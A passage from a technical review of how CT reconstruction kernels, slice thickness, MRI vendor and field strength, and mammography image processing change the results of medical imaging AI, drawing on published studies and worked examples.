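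Soliman also proposes that detection at 5 mm depends partly on chance, because a nodule may fall in the middle of a slice or straddle two. Sensitivity varied with position, from 61.9% to 79.5%, but this is weak evidence for the explanation. The detector did badly both on nodules centred on a slice and on those between slices, which is not the pattern expected from partial volume effects. The confidence intervals for the best and worst positions also overlap slightly, although Soliman says they don't.

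Slice thickness also affects the measured size of nodules that the software finds. In Lung-RADS, the American system for deciding on follow-up, a solid nodule moves from "benign" to "probably benign" at about 113 mm³. *Improved Consistency of Lung Nodule Categorization in CT Scans* reports that nodules were put in the wrong category 3.9 times as often on thick slices as on thin slices generated by a neural network. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* reports that volume measurements of 5 mm nodules were dependable on slices up to 1.25 mm thick, but those of 3 mm nodules varied widely whatever the settings.

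### Iterative and deep-learning reconstruction

Filtered back projection needs a fairly high dose to keep noise acceptable. Iterative reconstruction uses statistical models to separate signal from noise, which allows lower doses. But it alters the image's texture, and some radiologists think the result looks plastic. Deep-learning reconstruction, the newest type, uses a neural network to remove noise. GE trained its version, TrueFidelity, by comparing noisy low-dose images with clean high-dose ones.

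These methods add reconstruction options that can differ between hospitals. TrueFidelity has three strength levels and originally came with only one kernel. Gianko and colleagues wanted to compare that kernel with the newer Lung kernel, but their hospital didn't have the newer one, so they had to take the raw data to another hospital in the region. An AI model moved between those two hospitals could be given different images even though both used the same manufacturer's reconstruction software.

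Deep-learning reconstruction, a newer method, can also make measurements more accurate. In *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality*, D'hondt, Franck and colleagues (2024) put 18 printed nodules in a chest phantom and scanned it at six doses. Deep-learning reconstruction reduced errors in nodule volume by up to 50% compared with GE's iterative method, especially at very low doses and with a sharp kernel. The kernel still affected the errors more than either the reconstruction method or the dose did.

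### How a sharp kernel makes software miss nodules

In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) tested the commercial nodule program AVIEW LCS on several reconstructions of the same scans. The scans came from 300 consecutive participants in a Chinese screening trial, all examined on the same model of Siemens scanner.

Screening guidelines base the next step on the most worrying nodule, which the study calls risk-dominant. It defines this as the nodule with the largest solid part, provided the nodule is at least 30 mm³ and not calcified. Two radiologists agreed that 111 of the 300 scans contained one.

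| | Medium-soft, 1 mm | Sharp, 1 mm | Medium-soft, 2 mm | Soft, 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a risk-dominant nodule that the software flagged | 77.5% | 31.5% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Scans without one that it left unflagged | 87.3% | 91.0% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Radiologists' risk-dominant nodules that it detected | 87.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% | 84.7% |
| Agreement with radiologists on nodule type | 87.7% | 17.7% | 78.2% | 60.4% |

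With the sharp kernel, the software still detected most of the nodules but got their type wrong. It classified 46 of 62 nodules as calcified when the radiologists had judged them solid and uncalcified. Calcified nodules are usually harmless, so the software excludes them when selecting the risk-dominant nodule. If no other nodule qualifies, it reports the scan as negative, and the person waits for the next screening round. This happened in 58 of the 76 scans that the software missed with the sharp kernel. The software probably mistook these nodules for calcified ones because sharp kernels create bright voxels through noise and exaggerated edges, and calcium is also very bright on CT, but Mao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

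The soft kernel caused a different error. Of the 53 nodules whose type could be compared, the software classified 16 as nonsolid (hazy, with no solid core) when the radiologists had judged them solid. That error also disqualifies a nodule, yet sensitivity was no lower than with the medium-soft kernel at the same slice thickness. This may be because sensitivity was measured per scan, so the software got credit for flagging a scan even if it had picked a different nodule.

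The radiologists judged nodule type on medium-soft images, which gives the software an advantage when it analyzes images made with that kernel. This advantage can hardly explain a fall from 87.7% to 17.7%, but it is more of a concern for the smaller gap between the soft and medium-soft kernels.

Slice thickness made no significant difference, but the study compared only 1 mm with 2 mm. The AVIEW software, not the scanner, produced the 2 mm images by merging the 1 mm slices. The result fits Soliman's simulations, in which sensitivity barely changed up to 3 mm and dropped at 5 mm.

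The software did well on the medium-soft images from the same scan, so a hospital could avoid most of this failure by sending it those images.

### Nodule size and follow-up

A second study by Soliman, *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026), found a milder kernel effect with a different detector. It compared soft (B30f) and sharp (B80f) reconstructions of the same scans from the National Lung Screening Trial. Across 155 nodules that the detector found in both versions, the measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average. Eight nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 or 8 mm thresholds at which the Fleischner Society's guidelines change the recommended follow-up.

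The risk was concentrated near those cutoffs. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm changed category and none above 10 mm did, counting only changes bigger than the normal variation between repeat scans. The changes went in both directions, so some patients would get an unnecessary scan and others would miss one they needed.

The detector's confidence was about the same with both kernels. But this comparison includes only nodules that the detector found with both kernels, so it can't show whether one of them made the detector miss nodules.

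Soliman then changed one setting at a time in simulations on about 180 scans. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect their measured size. Changing the kernel affected measured size but not confidence. The detector rarely missed a nodule outright, so the noise result suggests that sensitivity could fall but does not show that it did. The simulated kernel was also unrealistic. It changed diameters by about 1 mm, roughly four times as much as the real kernels did, but changed fine texture only about an eighth as much. Developers who test their software only with simulated kernels could therefore overestimate errors in measured size and underestimate the effects of texture changes.

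Soliman argues that hospitals can't rely on the DICOM header to detect these changes. In phantom scans, the header's kernel field was "STANDARD" for both filtered back projection and iterative reconstruction. Four simple measures of noise and sharpness distinguished the two with an AUC of up to 0.995. The header is more useful for distinguishing soft from sharp kernels, and Krishnan and colleagues used the recorded kernel names to sort the trial's scans.

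Changing from a soft to a sharp kernel shifted the detector's internal features in nearly the same direction for all four manufacturers in Soliman's study, which used 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners. A classifier trained to recognise sharp images from three manufacturers also recognised them from the fourth, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that developers can learn something about other manufacturers' kernels by testing one manufacturer's, although similar internal changes do not guarantee equally large errors. All these results come from one detector and mostly solid nodules, and Soliman expects detection to be more fragile for hazy nodules.

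### Radiomic features

Radiomic features, especially those that describe texture, depend on the fine detail that kernels alter. In *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics*, Zhao (2021) reviews a study that scanned lung cancer patients twice on the same day and reconstructed each scan with two kernels and three slice thicknesses. Most of the 89 features were reproducible when the settings stayed the same, but many were not when one scan used a smooth kernel and the other a sharp one, even at the same thickness. Changing the thickness reduced reproducibility less. With the kernel fixed, the average concordance between 1.25 mm and 2.5 mm slices was above 0.8 for every group of features, where 1 is perfect agreement.

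Another study in the review compared images of 104 lung nodules and masses reconstructed with soft and sharp kernels. Average concordance was 0.38, and it rose to 0.84 after a neural network converted the kernel. The evidence on dose is less consistent. One phantom study found no clear effect of X-ray tube current, while another found that tube current had a larger effect in uniform materials than in textured, tumour-like ones.

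When researchers scanned a phantom on 100 scanners, a shared chest protocol reduced the variability of image features by 57% compared with each site's own settings.

Reducing the variability of features does not always improve a model. In 51 patients with lung cancer, a model that predicted a gene mutation had an AUC of 0.83 with thin, smooth images and 0.75 with mixed settings. But in a study of 726 people with head and neck cancer, a survival model scored 0.72 on the full, varied dataset and only 0.55 on the 511 patients with a uniform protocol. Tumour volume alone scored 0.73 in that study, so the texture features had little predictive value to add.

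### Differences between manufacturers

Zhu, Ozkara and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Imaging Acquisition and Protocol Variability on Artificial Intelligence Model Performance*, reanalysed a 2019 competition that tested four teams' models on 1,177 head CT scans from five institutions. The scanner's manufacturer was associated with accuracy for bleeding and stroke, but not for mass effect (brain tissue pushed out of place) or for judging whether a brain looked normal for its age. Thinner slices were associated with higher accuracy only for bleeding and mass effect. The choice of model affected accuracy on every task and had the most influence overall.

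The manufacturer result may partly reflect differences between the hospitals' patients, because manufacturer and institution overlapped so much that Zhu and colleagues had to leave institution out of the analysis.

At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the radiologist Merel Huisman said that up to 7% of patients change risk category depending on the vendor. This figure is much simplified, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Making data speak the same language* reports it without naming a study. The closest match is *Coronary Artery Calcification Scoring with State-of-the-Art CT Scanners from Different Vendors* (2014), in which Willemink, Vliegenthart and colleagues scanned 15 donated hearts on four manufacturers' machines. The median calcium score ranged from 332 to 469 across the machines. When they simulated those differences in 432 people at intermediate risk of heart disease, between 0.5% and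 6.5% changed risk category.

If that is the source, the figure is an upper limit for one measurement in people already near a cutoff. It doesn't apply to patients in general, and the study did not test an AI model. Changing the reconstruction method may matter less than changing the vendor. *Systematic assessment of coronary calcium detectability and quantification* compared four generations of reconstruction on one manufacturer's scanner. None of the 50 patients was wrongly scored as having no calcium, but only 12 had the low scores at which that error is most likely.

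Guo and colleagues found an average AUC drop of only 0.02 when they moved CT models between manufacturers, but their comparison could easily have missed a kernel effect. They grouped scans by manufacturer, and each group may have contained both soft and sharp images. AUC would also stay the same if an error raised everyone's emphysema score by the same amount. And their networks gave a single score per image or lesion, so they had no separate step like the one that discarded "calcified" nodules in Mao's study. For nodule software, the series a hospital sends may well matter more than the make of its scanner. The change in AUC also varied by task, with a fall of about 0.04 for judging whether lung nodules were malignant and a slight rise for detecting a virus-related type of throat cancer.

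## MRI: vendor, field strength and sequence settings

MRI has no equivalent of the Hounsfield unit, the physical scale on which CT values are based, so the same patch of white matter might have a value of 300 on one scanner and 1,200 on another even when both work correctly. The contrast between tissues also changes with the magnet and the settings, which is a harder problem for AI because simple rescaling can't undo it.

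### The signal equation

Hydrogen nuclei in the body, most of them in water and fat, line up slightly with the scanner's magnetic field. A radio pulse tips them out of line, and they give off a weak radio signal afterwards. The time constant T1 describes how quickly they line up again, and T2 describes how quickly their signal fades. Both are properties of the tissue. The site chooses the repetition time (TR), which is the interval between pulses, and the echo time (TE), which is the delay between a pulse and the recording of the signal. For a spin-echo sequence, one of the basic ways of timing the pulses, the signal is

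S = k · PD · (1 − exp(−TR/T1)) · exp(−TE/T2)

PD is the proton density, the amount of hydrogen in the tissue that can produce a signal. The bracket is the fraction of the magnetization that has recovered since the previous pulse, and the last factor is the fraction of the signal that remains when the scanner records it. *Ultra-High Contrast MRI* calls these three factors "tissue property filters", because each depends on one property of the tissue and at most one setting.

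The constant k covers everything else. *Towards quantitative intensity analysis of conventional T1-weighted images in multiple sclerosis* (2025) attributes it to technical properties such as receiver amplifier gain and coil design, and *The choroid plexus water density* (2025) calls it an "arbitrary scanner calibration factor". The constant can change between two scans on the same machine. Dividing an image by the brightness of a reference tissue cancels k but does not change the brightness ratio between two tissues, which depends on TR, TE and field strength.

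### Grey and white matter on two magnets

*Application of Quantitative MRI for Brain Tissue Segmentation* (West, Blystad and colleagues, 2013) measured T1, T2 and proton density in ten healthy adults at both 1.5 and 3 tesla. T1 was longer at 3 tesla, rising from 617 to 725 ms in white matter and from 1,235 to 1,299 ms in the grey matter of the frontal cortex. T2 was slightly shorter at 3 tesla in both tissues.

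With k set to 1, the white matter signal at 1.5 tesla for a TR of 500 ms and a TE of 10 ms is 64.5 × (1 − exp(−500/617)) × exp(−10/78) = 31.5. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| Settings | Field strength | White matter | Grey matter | Grey ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 500 ms, TE 10 ms (T1-weighted) | 1.5 T | 31.5 | 26.5 | 0.84 |
| TR 500 ms, TE 10 ms (T1-weighted) | 3 T | 28.5 | 24.9 | 0.88 |
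| TR 4,000 ms, TE 100 ms (T2-weighted) | 1.5 T | 17.8 | 30.2 | 1.70 |
| TR 4,000 ms, TE 100 ms (T2-weighted) | 3 T | 16.5 | 28.5 | 1.72 |

Only the ratios in the last column can be compared between magnets, because k differs from one magnet to another. Switching from T1 to T2 weighting reverses which tissue is brighter, while changing the magnet has a much smaller effect. Even a modest protocol change can have more effect than changing the magnet. For example, lengthening TR from 500 to 700 ms at 1.5 tesla raises the ratio from 0.84 to 0.89.

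The direction of the field-strength effect is less certain than the table suggests, because published relaxation times disagree. In *Quantitative Magnetization Transfer and Relaxation in Tissues at 3T*, Stanisz, Odrobina and colleagues found that T1 in freshly removed tissue was 62% longer at 3 tesla than at 1.5 tesla in grey matter and 22% longer in white matter. In West's volunteers the increases were only 5% and 17%. With Stanisz's relaxation times and West's proton densities, the T1-weighted ratio falls from 1.19 at 1.5 tesla to 0.90 at 3 tesla instead of rising.

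These changes in contrast can shift where software draws the boundary between tissues. *Comparison of structural MRI brain measures between 1.5 and 3 T* found that the same people's cortical grey matter measured 10.2% larger at 3 tesla than at 1.5 tesla.

### Coils, gradients and the manufacturer's software

Matching TR and TE does not guarantee matching images, because manufacturers' versions of a sequence also differ in pulse shapes, preparation steps and readouts. Yang and colleagues note that the operator cannot see or change most of these.

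The receiver coil is usually an array of small antennas, each of which picks up nearby tissue most strongly. Brightness therefore varies smoothly across the image, a pattern known as the bias field. In the equation, k differs from place to place, so the same tissue can have different values at the edge and in the middle of the head. Correction software estimates this pattern and divides it out, but some of it can remain.

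Gradient magnets encode position by making the field change at a constant rate across the body. Away from the centre of the scanner the rate varies, which stretches or squashes the anatomy in the image. Manufacturers correct this in software, but any remaining distortion affects measured shapes and volumes, and adjusting brightness cannot remove it.

The manufacturer's software also combines the signals from the coils, filters the raw data, evens out brightness and, on some newer scanners, reconstructs the image with a neural network. Choices made at each step alter sharpness, noise or contrast.

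*Deep-learning segmentation of the substantia nigra from multiparametric MRI* (2025), a small study of Parkinson's disease, tested a network trained on Norwegian scans to outline the substantia nigra, a small midbrain structure that loses cells in the disease. On 27 Canadian scans, its average Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1, was 0.007. The Canadian site used an essentially identical protocol, but its GE scanner implemented one of the preparation pulses differently and produced images with much more uneven brightness. A second network that received several types of MRI scored 0.44 on the same patients, but the simpler network did better on a third dataset, so the extra images did not reliably help.

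Measuring T1 and T2 directly avoids some of this dependence on settings. *Multi-parametric MRI synthesis for glioblastoma from quantitative MR fingerprinting* (2026) trained networks to generate standard types of brain MRI from other scans, then tested them at a second centre with another manufacturer's scanner. Networks given quantitative maps of tissue properties produced images close to the real ones, while networks of the same design given ordinary MRI produced images with poor contrast and blurred tumour boundaries. But the maps still depend on field strength. West and colleagues calibrated their tissue-measuring software separately for each field strength and still measured 66 mL less white matter at 1.5 tesla than at 3 tesla.

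### Disease classifiers moved between manufacturers

Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues tested how a change of manufacturer affects diagnosis in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* (2023). They used T1-weighted brain scans from four datasets, which were ADNI1 and ADNI2 (two phases of a large North American study of Alzheimer's disease), PPMI (a study of Parkinson's disease) and CALSNIC2 (a Canadian study of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS). Before training, they removed the skull, corrected the bias field, aligned every brain to a template and normalized the intensities. Networks could still classify the scans by manufacturer with more than 98% accuracy in three of the datasets and 93–96% in PPMI.

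The team then trained disease classifiers on scans from one manufacturer and tested them on scans from the other two. The table shows the accuracy (the share of scans classified correctly) of ADDFormer, generally the best of their networks. The three numbers in each cell are for held-out scans from the training manufacturer, scans from the other two, and scans from those two after harmonization with ComBat.

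| Dataset and task | Trained on GE | Trained on Philips | Trained on Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1, Alzheimer's disease | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.85 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.68 |
| ADNI2, Alzheimer's disease | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.68 | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.69 |
| ADNI1, mild cognitive impairment | 0.75 / 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.66 / 0.65 |
| PPMI, Parkinson's disease | 0.88 / 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.82 / 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.60 / 0.67 |
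| CALSNIC2, ALS | 0.82 / 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.68 / 0.71 |

Accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 transfers, the exception being the GE-trained network for Alzheimer's disease in ADNI1. The size of the loss depended on the direction of transfer. In ADNI2, the Philips-trained network lost 16 points of accuracy and the Siemens-trained network lost 3.

Some of the largest falls probably have little to do with scanners. In the GE part of CALSNIC2, the controls were on average six years older than the patients, but in the Siemens part they were five years younger. A network that picked up signs of ageing would learn to link them with controls in the GE part and with patients in the Siemens part. The GE part also contained only 49 scans, and the team set aside 15% for testing, so the score of 0.82 comes from about seven scans in each of five runs. For Parkinson's disease, Kushol and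 colleagues added healthy controls from ADNI2, particularly to the GE and Philips groups. Those controls were in their mid-seventies on average, while the patients were in their early sixties. The networks may have partly learned to recognise age or the source study, which would inflate the scores within those groups.

ADNI2 allows a better-controlled comparison because all its scans came from 3-tesla machines with the same resolution, and the groups had similar ages. Averaged over the three manufacturers, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.79. But the sites and settings still differed (GE scanners used a flip angle of 11° and the others 9°), and the share of patients with Alzheimer's disease ranged from 37% to 50%. Accuracy also depends on a decision threshold, so the results can't show how much of the loss a new threshold would have recovered.

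For training sets of similar size, mixing manufacturers also lowered performance. ADDFormer scored 0.89 with all the ADNI2 scans together. When the team cut the mixed set to a third, about the size of one manufacturer's share, ADDFormer scored 0.80, lower than any of the three networks trained and tested on a single manufacturer's scans.

ComBat usually lowered accuracy when Kushol and colleagues applied it to every voxel, treating each manufacturer as a site. Across four networks and 15 transfers, accuracy rose in 13 comparisons, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 41. They suggest that ComBat suits a limited set of measurements better than whole images. One likely reason is that the folds of the cortex differ between people even after alignment, so a voxel at a given position may contain grey matter in one person and fluid in another. The harmonized images had lost small details in the cortex.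 ComBat-GAM, a more flexible version, blurred the images so badly that the team did not test it on diagnosis.

### Models that held up

Song, Yi and colleagues had reported a much better result a year earlier in *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer's disease* (2022). They trained a network only on 3-tesla Philips scans from 3,957 people at one hospital in Seoul and tested it on 739 people from ADNI, only 34 of whom had Philips scans. The AUC was 0.94 on ADNI, compared with 0.99 in cross-validation on the Seoul scans.

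The network's design had a large effect on its AUC on ADNI. A plain version trained on the same scans had an AUC of 0.83. Processing each image slice separately raised it to 0.89, and instance normalization, which standardises the contrast of each image inside the network, raised it to 0.93. Two changes to the training method added about 0.01. At the Seoul hospital, no single change improved the AUC by more than 0.01, so a developer who tested only there would have had little reason to prefer the better design. Song and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, so their accuracy of 88% does not show how a cutoff fixed in advance would have performed.

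In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial program called Pi, using a fixed threshold, on 252 men, 42 from each of six British hospitals. The hospitals' scanners came from two manufacturers and included both 1.5- and 3-tesla machines. The AUC was 0.91 overall and ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 between hospitals. It was 0.92 at the hospital that had contributed nothing to the program's development.

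At the preset threshold, however, specificity ranged from 83% at one hospital to 23% at another. At the hospital with 23%, the program had a good AUC of 0.89 and found every significant cancer, but it also flagged roughly 24 of the 31 men without one. That hospital had supplied scans for development, so including a site in the training data did not ensure a suitable threshold for it. Giganti and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold for individual sites. The 23% is imprecise because there were so few men per hospital (the confidence interval runs from 9% to 37%), and differences between patients may partly explain it. The study also excluded poor-quality scans and men whose hospital had not used its preferred scanner or protocol, so results in everyday use could vary more.

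*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes a Dutch study of prostate cancer grading with GE, Philips and Siemens scanners, in which the average AUC of radiomics models fell from 0.75 to 0.54 on outside data. The study included only 107 patients, so overfitting may explain the drop as much as scanner differences do.

Results for other tasks are also mixed. *Domain Shift in Breast DCE-MRI Tumor Segmentation* (2026) cites a network for outlining glandular breast tissue that performed acceptably at another field strength and at an outside institution. A program in *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* (2026) recognised the type of scan with 84–86% accuracy for GE, Philips and Siemens, and 85% at both 1.5 and 3 tesla. Recognising scan types across scanners is easier than detecting a subtle disease, because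 scan types differ greatly in contrast. In *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* (2025), a scan-quality classifier trained on Siemens images had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad scans) of 84% on Philips images and 75% on GE.

*Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (2026) found that only 15 of 117 studies tested their models on outside or separate datasets. In the studies that did, performance fell by 2.5 to 15 percentage points.

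### Networks that reconstruct the image

An MRI scan is slow because the scanner collects its raw data line by line. Recording only some of the lines saves time, and a neural network can estimate the image from the incomplete data. Any diagnostic model that then uses this image also receives whatever errors the network made.

Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicMRI*, collected raw data from 3,096 scans of joints, bones and the spine, all from one 1.5-tesla Siemens scanner. They trained networks to reconstruct images from an eighth of the lines of raw data. Networks trained on a single protocol were "often brittle" on others. Those trained on fat-suppressed scans, in which the scanner cancels the normally bright signal from fat, worked best on other fat-suppressed scans and usually did worse on scans without fat suppression. A network trained on all the protocols performed best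 on average. The protocols also differed in how many scans they had and which body parts they covered, so differences in contrast may not explain the whole pattern.

Quality also fell between datasets from the same manufacturer. On MosaicMRI's knee scans, a network trained on MosaicMRI knees reached 37.95 dB, while one trained on fastMRI, an older public collection of Siemens scans, reached 33.04 dB, or about three times the squared error. On fastMRI, a network trained on fastMRI scored 36.90 dB and the MosaicMRI knee network scored 33.13 dB. A network trained on all of MosaicMRI's body parts reached 35.89 dB, so more varied training data recovered most of the loss. Arguello and colleagues did not test whether the remaining errors would change a diagnosis.

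### Low-field scanners

Scanners well below 1.5 tesla are cheaper and sometimes portable. *Low-field and portable MRI technology* (2025) reports that they make up about 78% of MRI units in Nigeria. Low-field images are noisier and have different contrast. According to *New clinical applications for low-field magnetic resonance imaging*, T1 is on average 32% shorter at 0.55 tesla than at 1.5 tesla, and T2 is 26% longer.

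At very low field, the contrast between grey and white matter can reverse. O'Reilly and Webb (2021), in *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue*, measured a T1 of 327 ms in grey matter and 275 ms in white matter at 0.05 tesla, and a T2 of 102 ms in both. With a TR of 500 ms, a TE of 10 ms and West's proton densities, grey matter is 28% brighter than white matter, whereas at 1.5 tesla it is 16% darker. A site can choose other settings to restore the usual contrast, but copying a protocol from a stronger magnet would give a network an unfamiliar image.

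Arguello and colleagues applied their reconstruction network, trained on 1.5-tesla scans, to 54 scans from a 0.55-tesla machine. Reconstruction quality was 29.59 dB, compared with 38.57 dB on the 1.5-tesla test scans. They had no network trained on low-field data for comparison, but some of the gap would probably remain even with one because the low-field reference images are noisy. Using all the 1.5-tesla training data instead of a tenth of it improved quality by less than 1 dB.

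AI can perform well on low-field scans. *Advances in automated fetal brain MRI segmentation and biometry* (2026) reports an international competition to outline tissues in the fetal brain, in which entrants' programs scored higher on the 0.55-tesla scans than on those from any other site. The organisers had picked high-quality images for that group and prepared them with software designed for low-field data, so ordinary low-field scans could well give worse results. *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes* (2025) found that brain volumes measured at 0.064 tesla differed substantially from those measured at 3 tesla, especially in fluid-filled spaces, and that networks trained to enhance the low-field images narrowed the gap.

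## Radiographs and mammograms: the manufacturer's image processing

Each pixel of an X-ray detector records how much radiation reached it. The machine corrects these readings for faulty pixels and uneven sensitivity and stores the result as a "for processing" image. This raw image has little visible contrast between tissues, so the manufacturer's software converts it into a second image, which DICOM calls "for presentation". Radiologists read this second image, and most AI systems take it as input.

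### From detector reading to displayed image

Part of the conversion is a contrast curve, which assigns a brightness to each raw value. It spreads out the values where the tissue of interest lies and squeezes the others together. Edge enhancement then exaggerates the difference between each pixel and its surroundings. In its simplest form,

new value = old value + strength × (old value − local average)

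Suppose a speck of calcium in the breast has a value of 110 and the local average is 100. An enhancement strength of 1 raises the speck to 120 and a strength of 2 raises it to 130, which doubles or triples its contrast. A noisy pixel with a value of 110 gets the same boost, so the software also smooths small fluctuations to reduce noise, which can blur small real structures. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) adds that some software makes more sophisticated adjustments that depend on the image's content. Z-score normalization can't undo these changes, because the change to each pixel depends on its neighbours.

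Processing settings can differ even between identical machines. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* used two GE chest X-ray units of the same model at one hospital trust in Cambridge, where radiologists had chosen different processing for each. It also reprocessed single exposures with different contrast, edge enhancement and noise reduction. Two standard measures of image similarity gave misleadingly good scores to a version with drastically increased edge enhancement, so a developer who relies on such measures could overlook a harmful change in processing.

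Raw images would avoid much of this variation, but hospitals rarely keep them. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) attribute this to storage costs in the British screening programme. Companies therefore train their products on processed images. Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong case for training on raw images instead, but hospitals would have to start saving them and find a way to send them to the AI while radiologists still read the processed ones.

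### What the header records

Mackenzie and colleagues collected header data from 498 British mammography systems, covering seven models from four manufacturers. Each model had between three and ten processing versions or settings in use. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines all used different settings. One unit with a Siemens machine used processing that was named after the unit and that no other Siemens system in the audit used. Radiation dose on Siemens machines also varied, from 80% to 150% of the standard level.

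The DICOM header contains some of this information, but in a form that few users could interpret. Each manufacturer puts its processing settings in a different field, often a private one that the manufacturer defines. Hologic's field holds up to 145 values. Many entries are strings of letters and numbers with no key, and some fields are empty or wrong. Manufacturers' release notes also sometimes omit changes made in a software update.

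The audit did not run any AI, so it can't show which of these differences affect an AI program's results. At least one kind does. A software upgrade in Aberdeen made an AI program recall about four times as many women, although the images looked almost the same to the human eye.

### One product on three mammography machines

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested iCAD's commercial product ProFound AI across different machines, using 22,673 mammograms taken in 2022 and 2023 at six sites of a Swiss screening programme. The product gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. Two radiologists had already read every examination. Screening detected cancer in 115 women, and another 15 had interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that the programme had judged clear.

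The team first looked for the best single threshold for all three machines. They used the Youden index, choosing the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They then repeated the search for each machine separately.

| | Siemens Inspiration | GE Pristina | Philips L50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 | 22,673 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 62 | 20 | 33 | 115 |
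| Interval cancers | 12 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 | 67 |
| **Common threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% | 81.8% |
| **Device-specific threshold** | 37 | 30 | 16 | – |
| Flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
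| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% | 87.7% |

Scores were much lower on the Philips machine, both for healthy women and for women with cancer. The gap was still about 10 points on average after the team adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other differences between the women. At the common threshold, the software missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips, compared with two of 62 on Siemens and two of 20 on GE.

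Low scores could also mislead a radiologist who sees them. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machine, but on the Siemens machine more than one examination in eight scores at least that high, and nearly all of those women are healthy.

### What a new threshold can repair

Device-specific thresholds corrected most of the mismatch. They cut the number of flagged examinations by about 1,300, nearly all on the Siemens machine, where the threshold of 23 had been too low. The software detected four more cancers on the Philips machine and two fewer on the Siemens. It still flagged 12.7% of examinations, twice the 6.3% that the programme's radiologists currently discuss at a consensus meeting.

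On the Philips machine, sensitivity rose only to 77.1%, and eight of the 33 screen-detected cancers remained unflagged. A still lower threshold would detect more of them but also flag more healthy women. Sensitivity and specificity on Philips add up to at most 169.1 percentage points, the sum at the threshold of 16 that maximizes the Youden index. Matching the 87.8% sensitivity on Siemens would therefore reduce specificity on Philips to at most 81.3%. The software would then flag at least 18.7% of healthy women on Philips, compared with 12.4% on Siemens. The difference arises because the scores of women with and without cancer overlap more on Philips, and changing the threshold cannot remove that overlap.

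The evidence for the lower scores is much stronger than the evidence for the greater overlap. The lower scores on Philips were measured across thousands of examinations, but the sensitivity there was measured on only 35 cancers, and its confidence interval (59.9% to 89.6%) includes the figure for Siemens. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same examinations they used to measure performance, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new patients. They suggest that programmes may need to stop using AI on some machines. That is a sensible precaution for the Philips machine, though a larger sample could show that a new threshold is enough.

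The study doesn't show why the Philips scores were low. An iCAD executive told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and Blum and colleagues suspect that the product was trained on too few Philips images. They also mention image processing, detector design, radiation dose and positioning as possible causes. Each site used only one machine at a time, so differences between machines may partly reflect differences between sites. Even without AI, the radiologists' cancer detection rate ranged from 3.9 per 1,000 on GE to 5.7 on Philips, and the team had no clear explanation.

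### The same machines with other products

The Philips result does not carry over to other software. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines. All three performed better on the Philips images. Applying a threshold chosen on Philips images to GE images reduced false positives by 39% to 78%, depending on the system, and cancer detection by 13% to 33%. Applying a GE threshold to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442% and cancer detection by 11% to 33%. Philips images therefore needed the higher threshold here but the lower one in the Swiss study, so a hospital can't rely on one correction for its machine to work with every AI product.

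The women in the Swedish regions were similar in age, breast density and cancer rate, so the machines are the more likely cause. But results also differed significantly between two regions that both used GE machines. Schurz and colleagues attribute this to an uneven mix of machine models and software versions, so a separate threshold for each manufacturer may still be too coarse.

Hickman and colleagues found a much more serious failure in models trained on only one manufacturer's images. The networks were meant to identify women whose breast density was in the top quarter. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide tumours. A network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens and 0.56 on GE, which is close to guessing. A network trained on GE images scored 0.97 on GE and below 0.7 on the other two. Five more Hologic networks, each trained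 on images from different women, all scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on Hologic images, so chance variation in training can't explain the drop.

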